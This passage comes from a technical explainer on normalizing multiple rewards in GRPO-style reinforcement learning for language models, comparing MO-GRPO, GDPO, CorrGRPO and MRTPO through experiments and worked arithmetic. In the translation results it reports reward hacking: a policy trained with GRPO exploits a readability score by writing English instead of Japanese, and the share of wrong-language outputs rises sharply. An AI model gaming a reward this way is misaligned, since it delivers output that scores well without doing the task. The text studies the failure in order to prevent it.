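When the rewards are added first, whether a headline meets the word limit determines the sign of its advantage, and ROUGE-L shifts the advantage by only a few hundredths. But if all four headlines met the limit, ROUGE-L alone would determine the advantages, which would range from −1.34 to 1.34. With the same weights, a metric's influence can therefore vary from almost none to total, depending on the article.

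In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) measured each reward's influence by its correlation with the final advantage. For uncorrelated rewards, this equals the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total. In their simulation, two independent rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, which gives correlations of about 0.20 and 0.98. Dr. GRPO, which skips the division by the standard deviation, has the same imbalance, because dividing every advantage in a group by one number doesn't change these correlations. Normalizing each reward before adding gives two uncorrelated rewards the same correlation with the advantage, 0.71.

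The researchers tested this on translation, using BLEURT and a readability score as rewards. The table shows their results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct translating English into Japanese. For the last column, GPT-4o mini compared each model's translations with the starting model's.

| Training | BLEURT | Readability | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
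| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO (each reward normalized separately) | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The readability score varied more than BLEURT, so GRPO mostly trained the policy on readability. The score penalizes difficult Japanese words, and the policy learned to avoid them by writing English. One such output scored 0.99 for readability and still scored 0.57 on BLEURT. In the same experiment with Chinese, the share of outputs in another language rose from 14.7% to 68.7% under GRPO and fell to 5.6% under MO-GRPO.

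Adding a large penalty for outputs not in Chinese fixed most of this without any change to the normalization. GRPO's share of such outputs fell to 1.2%, and its win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5%. MO-GRPO reached 74.0% with the same penalty, so most of its advantage in the first experiment came from a single loophole that a language check could close.

### Two outputs and two yes-or-no rewards

Adding the rewards first also discards information about how they combine. Suppose a policy writes two outputs for a prompt, and each output scores 0 or 1 on each of two rewards.

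| How the outputs differ | Totals | Advantages, adding first | Advantages, normalizing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second wins on one reward and ties on the other | 0 and 1 | −1 and 1 | −1 and 1 |
| The second wins on both | 0 and 2 | −1 and 1 | −2 and 2 |
| Each wins on one | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

If two outputs have total rewards of 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. If the totals are 0 and 2, both are 1. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1 and 1 in either case, so an output that scores higher on both rewards gets no more credit than one that scores higher on only one. Normalizing each reward before adding them preserves the difference, because each reward on which the outputs differ contributes −1 and 1, and two such rewards add up to −2 and 2.

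Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) give this example in *GDPO*, with values of 0.71 and 1.41 because they divide by the sample standard deviation. They also claim that normalizing first can distinguish outputs with equal totals, but their illustration is wrong. In it, three outputs score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. After normalization, the first reward gives 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41, and the second gives the opposite values, so the sum is zero for every output.

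The general claim is correct, and *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, gives a short proof. Suppose that, of four outputs, only the first passes test X, and only the second and third pass test Y. The first three each have a total reward of 1, so adding the rewards before normalizing gives each of them an advantage of 0.58. Normalizing each reward before adding gives the first output 0.73 and the other two 0.42, because fewer outputs passed test X.

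That extra distinction may not be useful, since X may have a low pass rate because it is an unreliable test rather than because it is harder. Liu and colleagues treat a method's signal as more precise if it can produce more distinct advantages, but adding random noise to the rewards would also increase that number.

### GDPO

GDPO, which NVIDIA published in January 2026, normalizes each reward within the group, adds the results, and normalizes the sums across the whole batch of prompts. The last step stops the updates from growing as researchers add more rewards. It divides by the same number for every prompt, so winning on two rewards still counts twice as much as winning on one. Without this step, some training runs failed to converge.

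MO-GRPO had already normalized rewards within the group four months earlier. Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, also proposed this in January, for models that identify car types and plant species in photographs. They argued that a format reward reaches its maximum early and then dominates the total. But once every output in a group receives the full format reward, subtracting the group mean removes it, so it can dominate only while some outputs still get the format wrong.

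Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on choosing and calling software tools. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the reward for the call's correctness ranged from −3 to 3. They averaged the results over five runs.

| Model | Measure | Before | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Right format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
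| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Accuracy | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Right format | 58.4% | 81.6% | 82.2% |

They also trained the smaller model without dividing by the standard deviation. Accuracy reached 29.3%, but no answer had the right format, probably because the correctness reward had a range six times as wide as the format reward. When all outputs for a prompt are equally correct, only format separates them, and the division scales those differences up to full-sized advantages. Without it, they stay small next to the advantages from correctness on other prompts.

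For mathematics, the rewards were 1 for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a set of competition problems, followed by the share of answers over the limit.

| Model | Before | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 10.8% | 29.4% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% / 71.3% | 54.6% / 2.5% | 56.9% / 0.1% |

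Both methods made answers shorter but less accurate, and GDPO lost less accuracy. Across five mathematics benchmarks and three models, GDPO had fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons, but its accuracy was higher in only 10, equal in one and lower in four. The abstract's claim that GDPO "consistently outperforms GRPO" therefore overstates the accuracy results. Unlike the tool-calling results, these are not averaged over repeated training runs.

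In a third experiment, DeepSeek-R1-7B wrote programs and earned rewards for passing tests, staying short and running without errors. The models trained with GDPO and GRPO passed about the same share of tests, but the GDPO model's programs had fewer errors and were less often too long. On one set of contest problems, both models passed 65.6% of the tests, but 2.5% of the GDPO model's programs had errors, compared with 3.9% of the GRPO model's.

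### An easy reward and a hard one

Staying within 4,000 tokens is much easier to learn than solving competition problems. With either method, the 1.5-billion-parameter model earned almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its accuracy fell at first. Liu and colleagues tried to prioritize correctness by lowering the weight on the length reward. With the 7-billion-parameter model, lowering it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the share of overlong answers, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased it. With a smaller weight, the policy learns an easy reward more slowly, but it may still learn it fully before it makes progress on the hard one.

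Making the easy reward, length, conditional on the hard one, correctness, worked better because a short wrong answer then earned nothing. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from the starting model's 55.4% to 57.7%, and 12.3% of answers were too long. GRPO with the same reward reached 53.3%, with 29.2% too long. Under this condition, changing the weight on length also had a more consistent effect, and lower weights led to more overlong answers.

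### Rewards that overlap

GDPO gives an output twice as much credit for doing well on two rewards as for doing well on one, even if both rewards measure nearly the same thing. For example, a policy trained on both BLEU and ROUGE-L could get double credit for a single improvement in wording.

CorrGRPO, published in September 2026 by Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, takes this overlap into account. It adds the rewards first, as GRPO does, but divides by a different number:

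A = (total reward − group's mean total) / √(sum of the correlations between all pairs of rewards)

The sum includes each reward's correlation with itself, which is 1, and counts every other pair twice. For two rewards with correlation ρ, it is 2 + 2ρ. The divisor is the square root of this sum, so it is about 1.41 if the rewards are uncorrelated and 2 if they are perfectly correlated. The method leaves out any reward that is the same for the whole group.

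In the two-output example, when one output wins on only one reward, the advantages are −0.5 and 0.5, because only that reward varies and the divisor is 1. When it wins on both, the advantages are −1/2 and 1/2, which are the same. CorrGRPO therefore counts two rewards that agree perfectly as one. This seems right for BLEU and ROUGE-L but less so for accuracy and format, which may agree in a small group only by chance.

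CorrGRPO changes only how strongly each prompt affects the policy, and leaves the relative sizes of the advantages within a group the same. In the headline example, the word limit would still outweigh ROUGE-L. The method's gains therefore cannot come from giving an underweighted reward more influence within a group.

CorrGRPO's advantages also depend on the units of the rewards, so multiplying every reward by ten makes the advantages ten times as large. GRPO's advantages stay the same. If half the outputs earn a reward with a weight of 0.6 and nothing else varies, GRPO's advantages are −1 and 1, and CorrGRPO's are −0.3 and 0.3. Using these smaller advantages resembles training with a lower learning rate, so a fair comparison requires tuning the learning rate separately for each method.

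Hu and colleagues trained coding models on seven rewards, including valid syntax, passing all tests and running quickly. The table shows the share of problems solved, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Qwen2.5-Coder model | Before | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.84% | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
| 1.5B | 32.48% | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
| 3B | 41.93% | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
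| 7B | 47.64% | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

CorrGRPO had the best average at every size, although the 1.5B model did worse on one benchmark than before training. In tool calling, it beat GRPO by 2.7 points with both Qwen2.5-7B and a 4B Qwen3 model, but that experiment did not include GDPO.

### Assigning each reward to its tokens

All these methods give every token in an output the same advantage. If a database query has the right format but uses the wrong column, the credit for the format and the penalty for the result both apply to the whole query.

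In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) proposed MRTPO, which distributes each reward separately across the tokens. It starts from GDPO's normalized rewards and estimates which tokens each one concerns. For each reward, the researchers write down the information available to the checking program, such as the required format, the database's error message or the correct query. They then feed the policy its own output twice, once after a prompt with all this information and once after a prompt that omits the information for that reward. The method treats the tokens whose predicted probabilities change most between the two prompts as the most relevant to that reward.

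Let q be the size of the change at one token, on a scale from 0 to 1, and q̄ the average over the output. The token's share of the reward's advantage is multiplied by

w = (1 − β) + β × q / q̄

Suppose β is 0.5 and a query has ten tokens. The wrong column name has q = 0.55 and the other nine tokens have 0.05, so the average is 0.1. The weights are then 3.25 for the column name and 0.75 for each of the others, which average 1 and so leave the total credit unchanged. If the penalty for the wrong result is −1 and every token also gets a format reward of 1, the column name gets −2.25 in total and every other token gets 0.25. With uniform credit, the two rewards would cancel at every token and the policy would learn nothing from the query.

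The table shows average accuracy on database queries and on instructions with several constraints, with the standard deviation over runs.

| Task and model | GRPO | GDPO | MRTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 65.37 ± 1.18 | 67.32 ± 1.66 | 68.60 ± 0.15 |
| Queries, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.93 ± 0.32 | 71.55 ± 0.27 | 73.15 ± 0.19 |
| Instructions, Qwen3-4B | 61.12 ± 0.34 | 61.37 ± 0.77 | 62.54 ± 0.32 |
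| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.54 ± 0.62 | 56.67 ± 0.77 | 57.36 ± 0.63 |

MRTPO's lead over GDPO is clearest for queries with the larger model, where it is several times the variation between runs. For instructions with Qwen2.5-7B, the lead is about as large as that variation. Part of the gain may also come from extra information, because MRTPO uses the correct query to locate errors within the output, while GDPO uses it only to decide whether the result is right. MRTPO needs no additional text generation, but it needs extra passes through the network for each reward.

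MRTPO can also be combined with methods that adjust the reward weights during training. One of these, SAW, raised GDPO's average on queries by 0.7 points with the 7B model but lowered it by 1.4 points with the 3B model.

### Tests by other researchers

Every result above for MO-GRPO, CorrGRPO and MRTPO comes from the method's own authors. GDPO has also been tested by outside researchers, in the CorrGRPO and MRTPO papers, which both compare it with GRPO. Those researchers had a stake in beating GDPO, but not in whether GDPO beat GRPO. On coding, GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 points at three of the four model sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 at the fourth. GDPO also led by 2.0 and 0.6 points on database queries and by less than 0.3 on instruction following. These gains are mostly smaller than those in NVIDIA's own tool-calling tests.

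In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models on mathematics without access to correct answers. They rewarded agreement among the sampled answers and the model's confidence in its own tokens, two rewards on very different scales. When they added the rewards before normalizing, the confidence reward dominated the gradient by about a factor of ten, and accuracy suffered. Normalizing each reward separately helped, but the policy still broke down at around step 240. Adding a penalty on the tokens that reduced the policy's entropy most prevented this.

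Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LightningRL*, also found it useful to normalize rewards separately when training models that write several tokens at once, with rewards for correctness and speed. Without separate normalization, training was noisier and slower and reached a lower peak. But if every output for a prompt is wrong, only speed affects the update under any normalization, because correctness doesn't vary. The researchers therefore discarded prompts with no correct output.

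Verma (2026) reports a failure in *What Broke & Why*, a self-published book on training with small budgets. He trained a search agent on five rewards, including answer quality, support from sources and the cost of searching. He tried four versions of his own method, which also normalizes each reward within the group, and none beat a single gated total. He attributes this to the rewards being related: better searches improved the answers but also cost more, so the normalized rewards partly cancelled out. This is weak evidence against GDPO, because one version crashed and another ran out of memory, but it does suggest that several minor rewards can dilute the main one when all have equal influence.

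### What separate normalization gives up

In the headline example, normalizing the rewards first put D above A. D broke the word limit, but its ROUGE-L score was 0.06 higher, and normalization turned this difference into a gap of 2.68, larger than the gap of 2 for the word limit. As under GRPO with one reward, the advantages would be the same if the ROUGE-L scores were a tenth as far apart. D would then still rank above A for a ROUGE-L difference of 0.006, which hardly justifies breaking a limit that an editor has set.

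Small differences are often noise, particularly with learned metrics, as BLEURT's sensitivity to surnames showed. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation raises the minimum noise in a prompt's gradient in inverse proportion to the variance of its rewards, so halving the standard deviation quadruples that minimum, other things being equal. GRPO already has this problem with the total reward, and normalizing each reward separately extends it to every component. A noisy, nearly constant metric has little effect when added to a reward that varies widely, but after separate normalization the two have equal influence.

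The same effect can make a skill the model has nearly mastered outweigh the others. Suppose 15 of 16 outputs have the right format and 8 have the right answer. After normalization, the gap between right and wrong is 4.1 for format and 2 for the answer. A formatting error then lowers the total reward about twice as much as a wrong answer, even though the designer gave both rewards the same weight.

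Separate normalization also removes differences in size that the designer intended. If a metric gives −25 to a translation in the wrong language and −3 to the other three in its group, the normalized penalty for the first is −1.73, the same as if it had scored −4. A second reward that favoured the wrong-language output could cancel that penalty. This problem did not appear in the Chinese translation experiment, where MO-GRPO with a large language penalty produced the fewest outputs in the wrong language.

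When rewards conflict, giving them equal influence can leave the policy almost where it started. Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that tends to favour long answers with a reward for matching the reference's length. GRPO raised Qwen's reward-model score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO, which gives the two rewards equal influence, ended at 5.51 and 0.44. The researchers consider staying close to the starting model the right outcome here, but it also means training achieved very little. They acknowledge that equal weights are a poor choice when one reward is less reliable or when one goal matters more, as safety may matter more than style. Weights applied after normalization can express such priorities on average, though they don't restore the difference between a slight fault and a serious one.

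Fixed scales avoid several of these problems. One can score a large sample of texts before training, calculate each metric's mean and standard deviation, and use those values throughout training. A metric that usually varies by 0.1 would then have little effect on a group in which it varies by 0.002, and a severe penalty would remain severe. Ichihara and colleagues tried this for translation, using means and standard deviations from an older set of texts. The policy did not exploit the readability score, and the results were only slightly worse than with MO-GRPO. They concluded that a reasonable scale matters more than normalizing within each group, but warned that the metrics' typical values differ between kinds of text, which can make training with fixed scales unstable.
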